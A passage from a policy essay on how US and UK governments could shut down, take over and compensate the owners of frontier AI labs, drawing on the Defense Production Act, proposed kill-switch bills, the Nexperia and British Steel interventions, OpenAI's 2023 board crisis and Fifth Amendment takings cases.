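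That is a good reason not to rely on a switch, but it is not much of a reason to reject one. A British shutdown would not stop criminals abroad from attacking British hospitals with a foreign model, but it would stop a system running out of control in a British data center, which is one of the cases the amendment was meant for.

The government then went further on testing with its own amendment, tabled on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Later regulations and a consultation with industry would supply the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more critical, writing that ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalize those that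 refused. A developer could come under the law simply because a British energy company used its model. Smith expected October 26 to be Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause, and feared that developers would release fewer models in Britain.

### What existing American law can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the strongest tool the president already has for directing a company's work. It lets him require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. He could, for example, order computing time on the hacking model to search the power grid's software for flaws, and the developer would have to make its commercial customers wait. The government would pay for the work. He can also allocate materials and facilities. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must first find that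 it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

The government can also use the act to require information from companies. Biden's order relied on it to make developers report safety-test results and large clusters of chips. According to the Cairo Review, this established the principle that the state may look inside private AI development.

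The act excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot use a priority order to make engineers stay. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may also generally refuse an order for something it does not supply. The second limit could have mattered in early 2026, when the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without those restrictions was a product it had never sold, and a court would have had to decide whether changing the terms of use made it a different product.

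The act also doesn't let the president take over a company. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies would need a similar power, and even the original one required compensation.

Export controls work in almost the opposite way, because they can only stop a company from supplying something. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign citizen inside the United States. The department has no direct power over an American's use of an American model, but a developer usually doesn't know the nationality of everyone who uses its service, so a strict enough control may force it to switch the model off for everybody. The department used this power against Anthropic's models in June.

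An official can act quickly under export-control law because it requires neither an incident nor a published threshold. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. But the official cannot use the law to make a developer test a model, hand over its weights or keep it running for hospitals. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act reasonably call the law awkward to use for a shutdown, since it was written to control what leaves the country.

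### The Cairo Review's forecast

A Cairo Review article predicts that the US government will take control of AI labs in stages. It would first gain visibility through reporting, testing and security requirements. It would then move to conditional permission, with officials having a say over some training runs, releases and users. In the third stage, it would integrate labs into its own operations through classified development, secure facilities and priority access to computing capacity. The government would seriously consider nationalization only after a crisis or if these stages failed to give it what it wanted. The article considers a lasting arrangement like the one for defense contractors more likely, in which labs stay privately owned under heavy state direction.

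It names four events that could push Washington towards the third stage or beyond. A model might cross a widely recognized threshold, for example in hacking or biology, especially if its developer called a general release unsafe. Officials might find out too late about a major training run or a jump in ability. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access. Or there might be a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

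This is a forecast of what would alarm officials, and most of it would be a poor basis for a law. Only the threshold depends on what a developer's own model can do. A developer could report everything, pass every safety review and still lose control of its work because a Chinese laboratory had announced a better model. It could not avoid that trigger and would have little warning.

The stages may also occur out of sequence. The Defense Department threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation, a third-stage measure, months before the June order set up even voluntary testing. The Cairo Review itself predicts that state control will grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. If so, officials will probably use whichever power is available, whether or not they have tried a milder one. A statute could prevent this by ranking the powers and requiring officials to explain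 why a milder one would not be enough.

### Stopping a model and running a company

Shutting down a model is a different power from running the company that made it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company's own engineers would carry out the shutdown, and the company would keep the preserved weights. The secretary could inspect but could not move the weights to a government data center or run the model there. Under the Defense Production Act, the government is a priority customer, and the company's managers still decide how to do the work.

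The proposals that would put someone else in charge of an AI developer provide no route from stopping a dangerous model to running the company. New Consensus's receiver could run a developer only if it was failing or likely to fail. Sanders's commission would vote half of the shares in any AI company with enough revenue. S. 2938 connects nationalization to superintelligence, but only as an option for officials to develop and send to Congress.

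There is a reasonable argument for leaving that gap. If the danger comes from people using the hacking model, a shutdown removes most of it, and the government needs no AI engineers of its own. The argument fails if hospitals and power companies depend on the model. Under Lieu's bill, the secretary would consider backup systems and earlier versions for such users, but an earlier version may not be able to find the flaws that criminals are about to exploit. The argument also fails if the company can't protect the weights, because an order to preserve them would leave them where a thief could reach them.

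Officials might try combining powers. After an incident, the secretary could cut off every user except the firms that maintain hospital and power-grid software, and the president could then order the developer to serve those firms first. The result would be close to the imagined official's list of users. But a test result would not be enough to allow this, because the officials would need both an incident and a defense need. The arrangement would also fail if the developer's engineers resigned.

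In Lieu's bill, the attorney general's power to sue for "appropriate relief" comes closest to linking reporting to takeover. Federal judges have sometimes appointed outsiders to run public institutions that persistently failed to obey court orders. In 2006, for example, a judge put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons. A judge might conceivably do the same to a developer that kept defying a shutdown order. But this would be a remedy for disobedience, so a company that obeyed would keep control however capable its model was.

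Congress could link reporting and takeover more firmly by adding a step between them. If inspectors found that a company under a shutdown order could not protect the model, the secretary could ask the D.C. Circuit to appoint a custodian for that model's weights. The company would keep its managers and its other products, so this would be much less drastic than a takeover. Lieu's bill already provides for the inspectors and the court. But the custodian would need a secure place to store the weights and, if hospitals were to keep using the model, enough chips and skilled staff to run it.

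## Keeping a lab running after a takeover

An official who takes over a whole developer has to decide how much of a large business to keep running. Keeping existing models in service for hospitals, banks and other customers requires machines, passwords, contracts and a modest number of engineers. Staying at the frontier also requires researchers who are willing to train the next model. A legal order can secure most of what is needed for the existing models, but it can't make researchers do good work.

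Suppose Congress has passed a much stronger law than any of the current bills, and the imagined official has gained control of the entire company.

### The first day

Her most urgent job is to take custody of the weights, which means controlling every copy and deciding who may use it. The copies that serve customers have to sit on running machines, often in several data centers, so she can't lock them away. Instead, she mostly has to control the passwords, hardware keys and administrator accounts that let somebody copy the weights, alter them or switch off the service.

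She would first ask the company's security team for a list of every copy and every account that can reach one, then block large transfers out of the network and require two people to approve any export. Replacing the credentials takes longer. If she cancels every administrator's account immediately, she may lock out an engineer who is needed to fix a crash, but waiting until Friday gives an angry administrator most of a week to take a copy.

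A court can order employees to hand over their credentials and punish those who refuse, but it can't undo the theft of a model's weights. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn that losing a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond to an emergency. They want protections in place before developers build such models. That advice is especially relevant to a takeover, because thieves could exploit the confusion. For example, a phishing email telling staff to reset their passwords on the new administrator's instructions would look normal just after a takeover.

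### The first month

Keeping the service running over the next few weeks depends mostly on its suppliers, customers and engineers carrying on as before. The official's legal powers help more with some of these groups than with others.

| What the lab needs | What an order can secure | What an order can't secure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and credentials | Handover of known copies, keys and accounts | The return of every stolen copy |
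| Cloud computing | Continued supply from domestic companies, if the law covers them | Supply from a foreign company |
| Chips | Priority for existing domestic stock | Chips that nobody has made yet |
| Customers | Service for hospitals and other listed users | Customers' willingness to renew |
| Foreign subsidiaries | Instructions from the parent company | Obedience, if local managers or governments resist |
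| Research staff | Confidentiality and the return of documents | Their staying, or working hard |
| The next training run | Machines, data and money | The judgement to use them well |

A cloud company's contract may let it cancel or demand advance payment when control of a customer changes. The official could order a domestic supplier to continue, but she would still have to pay. She would also need technicians and spare parts, since some chips fail every day in a cluster of tens of thousands. The blogger jhallard estimates in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government could move existing data-center capacity from one lab to another in weeks, if the receiving lab could use it. New chips take months or years to arrive.

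Hospitals will want the same model at the same price, with technical support when it fails. Many will also sign up a second supplier. An order can require the developer to serve hospitals, but it would be strange for it to stop them from leaving.

Security measures could drive away the people who keep the service running. Frontier labs employ many people who hold visas or a second citizenship, so a rule admitting only citizens with security clearances would make the weights safer from spies but leave teams short of staff. Restricting access to the weights would be better than restricting access to the building, because most researchers can do their work without being able to download a complete model.

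### Nexperia and its Chinese factories

A Dutch intervention in 2025 showed that much of a company can lie beyond a government's reach. On September 30, the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, against Nexperia. Nexperia is a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and its simple chips go into cars all over the world. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Karremans told parliament he had serious indications that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a Chinese company the executive owned. The firm also notes that the act contains hardly any criteria for using its powers.

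For one year, the order barred Nexperia from moving parts of the business or dismissing its executives without permission, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). The minister could also block or reverse company decisions, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains. Ordinary production was supposed to continue.

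On October 4, China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain finished parts. Nexperia sends components made in Europe to China for finishing, as DW explains, so the ban cut European carmakers off from these chips. Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico, the Associated Press (2025) reported. China later exempted chips for civilian use, and Volkswagen received its first deliveries, according to TechInformed's *China eases Nexperia chip export curbs for civilian use*.

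Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days, citing constructive meetings with the Chinese authorities. By then, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had done more than he had to change who ran the company. On October 7, at the request of some of Nexperia's executives, it suspended the chief executive, appointed a director with the decisive vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The finance chief became interim chief executive, and the heads of operations and legal affairs stayed. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government denies any part in the court's decisions.

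The new managers ran the European business without much trouble but lost control of the Chinese one. In its November 19 *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accused the Chinese units of ignoring head office, refusing to pay for silicon wafers, opening their own bank accounts and telling customers to send money there. The units had also taken the corporate seals, the stamps that make Chinese company documents binding. China's commerce ministry blamed the Dutch side for halting wafer supplies, according to MLex's *China warns Netherlands over Nexperia dispute, blames Dutch govt for chip disruption* (2025). Nexperia replied that it had supplied wafers throughout October and was now selling some directly to customers.

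In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered an investigation at Nexperia and kept its measures in place. *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* acknowledges that a rift opened after the court's October ruling and severely disrupted production. It also stresses that Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and that the court was not judging the minister's order.

Nexperia and Wingtech are now further apart. Nexperia wants about $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On November 11, 2026, the court told Wingtech to stop obstructing the company and to let the court's appointees look for investors. Wingtech says the penalties could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech also claims that the appointees proposed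 giving outsiders control of everything except the Chinese companies. The appointees deny trying to expropriate Wingtech. In Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), Wingtech maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive still thinks a reunion with the China operations is possible.

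Nexperia's loss of five Chinese subsidiaries contributed to one-off losses of $1.18 billion in 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Revenue fell only about 1%, to $2.04 billion, but this is weak evidence of resilience because the accounts reflect the split only from October 1. Nexperia and its customers bore most of the cost of the disruption; the Dutch state had written a short order and promised no money.

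A frontier developer doesn't have to send its models abroad for finishing, so it could avoid Nexperia's worst problem. But it may have research offices and data centers in other countries. If a foreign subsidiary's data center holds a copy of the weights and local staff hold the passwords, the subsidiary could keep serving customers and collecting their payments, much as Nexperia's Chinese units did. Before announcing a takeover, the official would want the most dangerous weights at home and the credentials for every other copy under central control.

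A government that stepped in at the local branch of a foreign developer would be in a much worse position. British officials could take over an American lab's London office and find that headquarters in California had already cut off the office's access to the models.

### British Steel and the daily bill

Britain's takeover of a steelworks went more smoothly but has cost the government much more. In April 2025, British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country. A blast furnace is very hard to restart once it goes cold. On Saturday, April 12, Parliament met and passed an emergency law that let ministers direct the company's work while Jingye kept the shares. The government paid for raw materials and wages, and the furnaces stayed lit.

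By June 18, 2026, the government had provided British Steel with £555 million, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). That is about £137,000 for each of the company's 4,052 employees. The rescue was still costing £1.3 million a day in September. Temporary control had become ownership on July 16, when a new act allowed ministers to take steel companies' shares or property, as Morning Star's *British Steel nationalisation leads to unions calls to bring down energy prices* (2026) reports. In The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026), public ownership is described as "necessary" to protect the national interest. The Public Accounts Committee welcomed the rescue but complained that officials had no credible plan for the company to cover its own costs and could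 not give even a rough estimate of the final cost.

British Steel's workers had good reason to cooperate, because the government was saving their jobs and there was no other British blast furnace where they could work. Researchers at a successful AI lab would have plenty of other job offers and might think the government was putting their work at risk.

Unlike British Steel, a successful lab could pay its own bills at first. But its computing commitments may run to tens of billions of dollars, and they would continue even if the official cut off most of its customers. Suppose a lab takes in $100 million a day and spends $80 million. If an order removes a product that brings in 30% of revenue, the lab starts losing $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. Somebody has to cover that loss or choose what to cut. Research for the next model is the easiest thing to cut, since no customer is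 using that model yet.

### The first year, and why researchers might leave

The blogger jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, thinks a government that forces a takeover of such a lab will end up controlling one that has fallen behind. jhallard makes the argument through a fictional sequel to the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic.

The department first obtains an existing model on its own terms. Within three months, better models are available elsewhere. The department then demands the newest model, which refuses some military and surveillance work because of the way Anthropic trained it. Taking custody of the weights doesn't remove those refusals, so the department compels the company to retrain the model. The company does, but the job takes twice as long as usual because employees, without going on strike, stop working late and write careful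 memos to protect themselves.

Three or four senior people then leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models safe. Their colleagues have to reorganize and learn to run systems that only the departed staff understood. As the company's finances weaken, the state guarantees its computing bills in return for board seats and more oversight. Security clearances divide the staff, and customers gradually leave, as do the employees who came for the money. By the end, the best models come from elsewhere.

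The most persuasive part of jhallard's argument concerns tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do but have never written down. An official can seize a lab's code and experimental records, but not its researchers' sense of which odd results to investigate. As evidence, jhallard cites Meta, which hired leading researchers from rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up by early 2026. But Meta was assembling a new team, while a state that took over a lab would inherit one that already worked.

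The rest of the story depends heavily on what the government asks for. The researchers in the story leave because the state makes them remove safety behavior they believe in, but some of them might welcome an official who wanted to keep a hacking model away from criminals. The story also involves only one lab. If the state stepped in at every developer that crossed the threshold, researchers who disliked working under government control would have fewer places to go, though they could still start a company or move abroad.

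The harm from a lab falling behind depends on why the state took over. At the pace METR measured in November, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a lab that trained nothing for a year would have models that could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as its best rivals' models could. That gap would be disastrous for a government that wanted an advantage over China, but tolerable for one that wanted only to guard one dangerous model and keep hospitals supplied.

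### What OpenAI's staff did in 2023

The best real-world evidence of how researchers can resist unwelcome new management comes from OpenAI. On Friday, November 17, 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three senior researchers resigned that day, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist. By Monday the board had appointed a second interim chief executive, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter of protest. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, was among those who signed. Late on Tuesday, the company announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

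OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it lost control in five days. That supports jhallard's view that authority over a lab is worth little if the staff can leave together. It also suggests that a staff revolt could happen far faster than the gradual decline the essay describes.

But most of the staff never had to carry out their threat, so nobody knows how many would have left. Leaving also looked unusually easy, because Microsoft had the chips and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. The employees had money at stake too, because Altman's dismissal jeopardized a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at around $86 billion. ChatGPT kept running throughout, which fits the idea that a lab can keep its existing models in service for at least a few days while its future is in serious doubt.

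### If AI does the research

Staff may have much less leverage now than in 2023. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, and Anthropic has said it may soon reach its threshold for automated research. If AI can do most of a researcher's job, the official can lose more researchers and still keep the lab running.

jhallard accepts this point and thinks it could undo the rest of the argument. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If it needs only 15 executives overseeing automated research, the government can put pressure on each of them, as it is used to doing with defense contractors. A patient government might simply wait until then.

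Reaching Anthropic's threshold wouldn't show that this point has arrived, because a doubling in the speed of AI progress can be enough to meet it. A lab could progress that quickly and still need certain people more than ever. If AI does 90% of the work on a training run and a dozen people do the rest, losing those people could still stop the run.

Automation also complicates the official's effort to restrict the hacking model, because the same model may write the lab's code. If she leaves the lab's researchers off her list of users, their work slows immediately. If she includes them, she needs people who can check what the model is doing, and in jhallard's story the safety researchers are the first people the lab loses. The lab may also depend on a rival's model. The essay cites reports that staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote software with Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic ended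 their access.

The choice of capability trigger therefore affects how hard the takeover would be. By the time a model could replace a whole research department, the state might need very few of the lab's staff. A threshold based on hacking ability could be reached years earlier, when the lab still depended on hundreds of them.

### A continuity plan

A frontier developer would need a plan for continuing to operate under new management, whereas a bank's living will describes how to wind the bank down. The developer would have to write most of this plan before it was close to any capability threshold.

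The plan should name current employees as interim heads of the company, its security, its operations and its research, with a deputy for each. Nexperia's interim team came largely from inside the company and was still in place a year later. But Murati was also an insider, and she sided with the staff, so the people named should agree in advance to serve. Their colleagues should know who they are, and the official should be able to reject anyone too close to the owners.

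The official also needs to know who else is indispensable. In *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a regulated lab by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 10 to 12 government examiners work permanently at the lab and know its key people. The lab also reports every quarter on how much of its research is done by AI. The examiners have no power to run the company, but their knowledge would be very useful to an official who had to.

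Retention pay should go to people who stay, perhaps half after six months and half after a year. Paying 200 people $5 million each would cost $1 billion, or about 2% of a year's revenue at the rate Anthropic was approaching in May. The company should set the money aside beforehand, so that nobody has to wait for Congress to approve it. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, though, and may care more about what the official can make them do. For them, the plan could promise that no one will have to remove a model's safety restrictions without an independent review.

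An outside party should hold an encrypted copy of each model in service, along with the software and instructions needed to run it. New Consensus proposed a similar escrow for failed AI companies' code. No single person should be able to unlock the copy, so the plan could split the key among three holders and require any two to unlock it. The developer would have to update the copy with every release. Escrow also gives thieves another target, so it is worth the risk only if the outside party protects its copy at least as well as the developer protects its own.

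Contracts with cloud companies, chip suppliers and data-center landlords should bar the supplier from ending the contract because of a step-in, and require it to take instructions and payment from the official. The developer should get these terms when it signs the contract, while suppliers still want its business. With foreign suppliers, the contract may be the only protection available.

The official and the interim managers should then rehearse. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills for AI emergencies, after which officials revise their plans to fix what went wrong. In a drill for a takeover, the managers might replace the administrators' credentials one Saturday, start the escrowed model on separate machines and use it to serve a few willing hospitals for four hours. They would record how long each step took and check that the model gave the same results as before. This would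 reveal problems such as a missing password or an outdated instruction, but little about whether researchers would stay.

Finally, customers need a fallback model in case the official has to switch the main one off. An older model from the same developer is easier to arrange, but a rival's would still work if the developer's whole network failed. Neither is likely to find software flaws as well as the hacking model does, though either might be good enough to summarize patients' records or answer a bank's customers. Hospitals and banks should test their software with the fallback at least once a year, since a program that works well with one model can fail with another.

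## Compensation for owners

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation." If Congress has authorized it, the government can take over an AI company against its owners' wishes, but it has to pay them. Courts normally set the payment at market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller.

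Whether the government owes owners compensation depends mostly on how it intervenes. If it physically takes property, it nearly always has to pay. If it runs a business temporarily, it owes something like rent. If it leaves the owners in possession but restricts what they may sell, it usually owes nothing, even if they lose a lot of money.

Owners can claim compensation even if the law that authorizes the takeover doesn't mention it. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no compensation clause, but a developer that thought a shutdown order had taken its property could still sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A compensation clause would mainly spare both sides several years of argument over the amount owed.

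### Custody of the weights

An AI step-in would come closest to an ordinary seizure if the imagined official moved the hacking model's weights to a government data center and kept the developer out. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins that growers had to hand over to a federal program, the Supreme Court confirmed that the strict rule on physical seizure covers movable goods as well as land. A storage drive is movable, but nearly all of its value is in the file on it, so the developer would also have to show that the weights themselves are property.

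A lab's best argument for compensation is that its weights are a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's secret test data on its pesticides could be property, and that the government's disclosure of such data could be a taking. It is less settled whether the Takings Clause protects patents, and Feldman (2023) questions the view of several recent scholars that it does. That dispute may affect a lab's patented inventions, but labs protect their weights by keeping them secret.

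The official might instead take a copy of the model and let the developer keep using the original. If she guarded the copy well, the developer would lose little. But if she gave it to a rival lab to run, the developer would lose its secret and could claim much of the model's value as compensation.

In an emergency, the government may not have to pay the owners. In December 1941 the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it owed the owners nothing. Government lawyers would cite that case if thieves were already inside the developer's network and the official ordered it to delete the weights. The case would help them much less if she kept the weights for six months and used the model to search the power grid for flaws. Merrill argues in *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”* that courts should consider what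 those words imply when deciding whether to require compensation. Searching the grid sounds like a public use of the model in a way that deleting it doesn't.

### Temporary management

In November 1942 the army took over the Kimball Laundry, a family business in Omaha, to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who were the main shareholders stayed on as operating manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The army returned the laundry in March 1946, and the company said its customer base had become worthless.

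In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court approved a rent of $70,000 a year for the army's temporary takeover of a laundry, plus about $46,000 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. The owners had wanted the difference between the property's market value before and after the takeover, but the court refused because everyone had known the takeover was temporary. By five votes to four, it also held that the government had to pay for the temporary use of the laundry's customer relationships if the owners had solid evidence that a buyer would have paid for them. The dissenters objected that the army had never used those relationships, but the majority replied, quoting Justice Holmes, that "the question is what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained."

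If the official ran a lab for six months in which its models would otherwise have earned $3 billion after costs, that sum would be a reasonable starting point for the rent. The rent wouldn't include the benefit to the country of a safer power grid. If a third of the senior researchers left and the lab later spent $2 billion replacing them, it would probably struggle to recover that money, because Kimball's owners could claim only what their customer relationships were worth during the army's stay, not the cost of winning customers back.

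A laundry's machines are also still useful after three years, but a frontier model may be obsolete after one. A fair rent would have to account for the state having used the model during the months when it was most valuable.

The state may also have to cover an owner's losses. In May 1943 the government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike and required mine officials to act as government agents. One company, Pewee Coal, lost $36,128.96 before it got its mine back in October. A lower court ordered the government to pay only $2,241.26 of this, mainly for a wage increase the government had imposed. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that award in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), again by five votes to four.

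All nine justices agreed that there had been a taking. Four thought that a government running a business should keep its profits and bear all its losses, like any other proprietor. Justice Reed, who cast the fifth vote, thought it should bear only the losses it had caused. The dissenters would have awarded nothing. Reed's narrower view is the safer guide, since there was no majority without him.

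If the official cut off customers and a profitable lab began losing $10 million a day, all five justices in the majority, including Reed, would have made the government cover the loss. If the lab was already losing $10 million a day and the official changed nothing, the other four would still have made the government cover all of it, but Reed would not have made it cover any. Labs have often lost money, so a step-in law should settle who bears losses that would have occurred anyway. The four justices accepted that the government and the owner could agree on a different arrangement.

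### A release ban

The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories above it, but New York City refused because the station was a protected landmark. In *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much the owner had lost, how far the refusal upset the expectations behind its investment, and what kind of action the city had taken, since a physical invasion is more likely to count as a taking than a general rule is. The court found no taking that required compensation, because the owner could keep running the station and earn a reasonable return. It judged the loss against the whole site, not just the airspace.

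If the official banned the release of the hacking model, the developer would still have its older models, its staff and its data centers. A court would probably compare the loss with the value of the whole company. The developer could try to make the loss look total by putting the model in a separate subsidiary, but judges would probably recognize the tactic.

Owners may receive no compensation even for a very large loss. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles shut down a brickyard whose owner said the land was worth $800,000 for making bricks and $60,000 for anything else.

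The closest case to a release ban is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The War Production Board had closed non-essential gold mines in 1942 so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent work. The U.S. Supreme Court found no taking because the government had not occupied or used the mines. The developer's claim would be weaker, because the hacking model might endanger people, which gold mining did not. A brief from the U.S. Department of Justice describes a West Virginia coal company that had to stop mining in 1986 because the ground above was sinking and endangering the public. The company sued for compensation and lost. *Per Se Non-Takings* finds a surprisingly wide range of cases in which courts reject such claims outright, without weighing the owner's loss.

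Besides imposing reporting duties, *The Frontier Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a cabinet secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The rules on notice, hearings and expiry don't provide for any payment.

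A single order would be very unlikely to count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But lakeside land keeps its value, and a developer could argue that a year of renewed orders had destroyed most of a model's value.

These rules give officials a financial reason to prefer a ban to custody, even when the developer can't protect its weights from thieves.

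### How earlier takeovers set the price

President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917, when they could not cope with wartime traffic. Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the government would pay each railroad its average annual operating income for the three years to June 30, 1917, and return the property in about as good repair as before. If the average was unfair, for example because a company had just built a new line, the president could agree to a different sum. A company that rejected his offer could go to a board of referees and then to the Court of Claims. The owners got their railroads back in March 1920, after the government had lost roughly $1 billion running them.

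The three-year average worked because railroads had fairly steady incomes. Suppose a lab lost $6 billion in its first year and $2 billion in its second, then earned $5 billion in its third. Its average income would be minus $1 billion a year, so the formula would give it nothing even though it had become very profitable. Congress could use the latest quarter instead, but that could underpay the owners if the lab's income doubled during the takeover. The right of appeal and the duty of repair would be easier to apply to labs. Keeping a lab in good repair might include providing enough money and computing time to continue research on the next model.

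The takeovers of 2008 were rescues, and the owners did much worse. That September the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, and the government received almost 80% of the company's shares. Starr International, a large shareholder led by AIG's former chief executive, sued. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares but awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. An appeals court later threw out the ruling against the Federal Reserve, ruling that any claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders.

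The terms for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came from contracts between the Treasury and the government conservator that had just taken charge of both companies. The Treasury promised to cover their losses. In return, it got preferred stock paying a 10% dividend and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. In 2012, as the companies were returning to profit, the two agencies changed the contracts to give the Treasury nearly all their profits. Shareholders sued, claiming that this was a taking, and lost. A federal appeals court reasoned that, once the conservator had lawfully taken control, the companies had no right to keep the government away from their assets. In 2023 a jury awarded shareholders about $612 million for breach of an implied duty in their shareholder contracts, not for a taking.

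Britain nationalized Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in February 2008, after five months of emergency loans from the Bank of England. Parliament told the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn all its support, and the Treasury added the assumption that the bank could not continue in business. The shares had last traded at 90 pence, but on those assumptions the valuer found them worthless. Shareholders argued that the bank had more assets than debts and had only needed time. They lost in the British courts and, in 2012, at the European Court of Human Rights.

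In the AIG and Northern Rock cases, the owners' compensation depended on what they would have had if the state had done nothing. Under this approach, the owners of a failing company may be owed nothing, but the owners of a successful AI lab would be owed a great deal because their company would still be very valuable without state action.

Northern Rock also shows that a legislature can largely decide the price by telling the valuer what to assume. A legislature could reasonably tell a lab's valuer to ignore a government loan guarantee that no bank would have offered, but not to assume that the lab had no permission to operate, because any licensed business would be nearly worthless on that assumption.

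### Which day's value

Suppose a lab is worth $400 billion before its new model passes the hacking test. After the test, it would be worth $900 billion if it could sell the model freely, but a law restricts sales and its value falls to $200 billion. The state now wants to buy the whole company.

| Value used | Owners receive | Change from before the test | Who has a reason to do what |
|---|---|---|---|
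| Before the test | $400 billion | None | The state gains by buying after a success |
| After the test, with free sales | $900 billion | A gain of $500 billion | Developers gain by racing to the threshold |
| After the restriction | $200 billion | A loss of $200 billion | Developers gain by avoiding or hiding a pass, and the state by restricting sales before it buys |

The $900 billion price would reward the owners most for building something the law considers too dangerous to sell. The state could abuse the $200 billion price by restricting sales, buying the company and then lifting the restriction, which would leave it with a company worth $900 billion. Congress could discourage this by giving the former owners most of the gain if the state lifted the restriction within, say, five years.

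American courts normally value property on the day of the taking. By then the lab is worth $200 billion if the court counts the restriction and $900 billion if it doesn't. Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own plan to acquire the property. For example, if a city announces that it will demolish a street and house prices there halve, the city can't then buy the houses at the lower price. A restriction that was the first step in taking over this particular lab should therefore not reduce the price.

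But courts do consider general limits on what an owner may charge. During the Second World War, the army requisitioned a trading company's pepper and offered the legal ceiling price of 6.63 cents a pound, while the company wanted 22 cents. In 1950 the Supreme Court ruled that the ceiling price was enough. If every developer with a model above the threshold faced the same sales restriction, whether or not the state meant to buy the company, the $200 billion figure would be much easier to defend.

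A law that promised the $400 billion price could therefore pay twice the constitutional minimum or less than half of it. The best solution may be for Congress to restrict sales through a separate, general rule and then pay the pre-test price. The owners would get what investors thought the company was worth before the test, and a developer would gain nothing by racing. The law could use the average price over the 90 days ending a month before the test, so that rumors of the result would not affect it. If a lab's shares did not trade, independent valuers would have to estimate its price.

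A temporary step-in raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The state might owe billions of dollars in rent for a model that its developer could otherwise sell to anyone, but it would owe far less if a general rule already barred most sales.

### A price without goodwill

New Consensus would ignore market prices. Under its plan, the state would calculate compensation by adding the resale value of tangible assets to the value of "proven" intellectual property, then subtracting debts. Intellectual property is proven only if it has already earned revenue. Goodwill and brand value would count as zero.

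Suppose the $400 billion lab has chips and buildings that would sell for $40 billion, proven software worth $50 billion and debts of $30 billion. The formula gives $60 billion. The hacking model adds nothing because it has never been on sale, even though it is the reason for the takeover.

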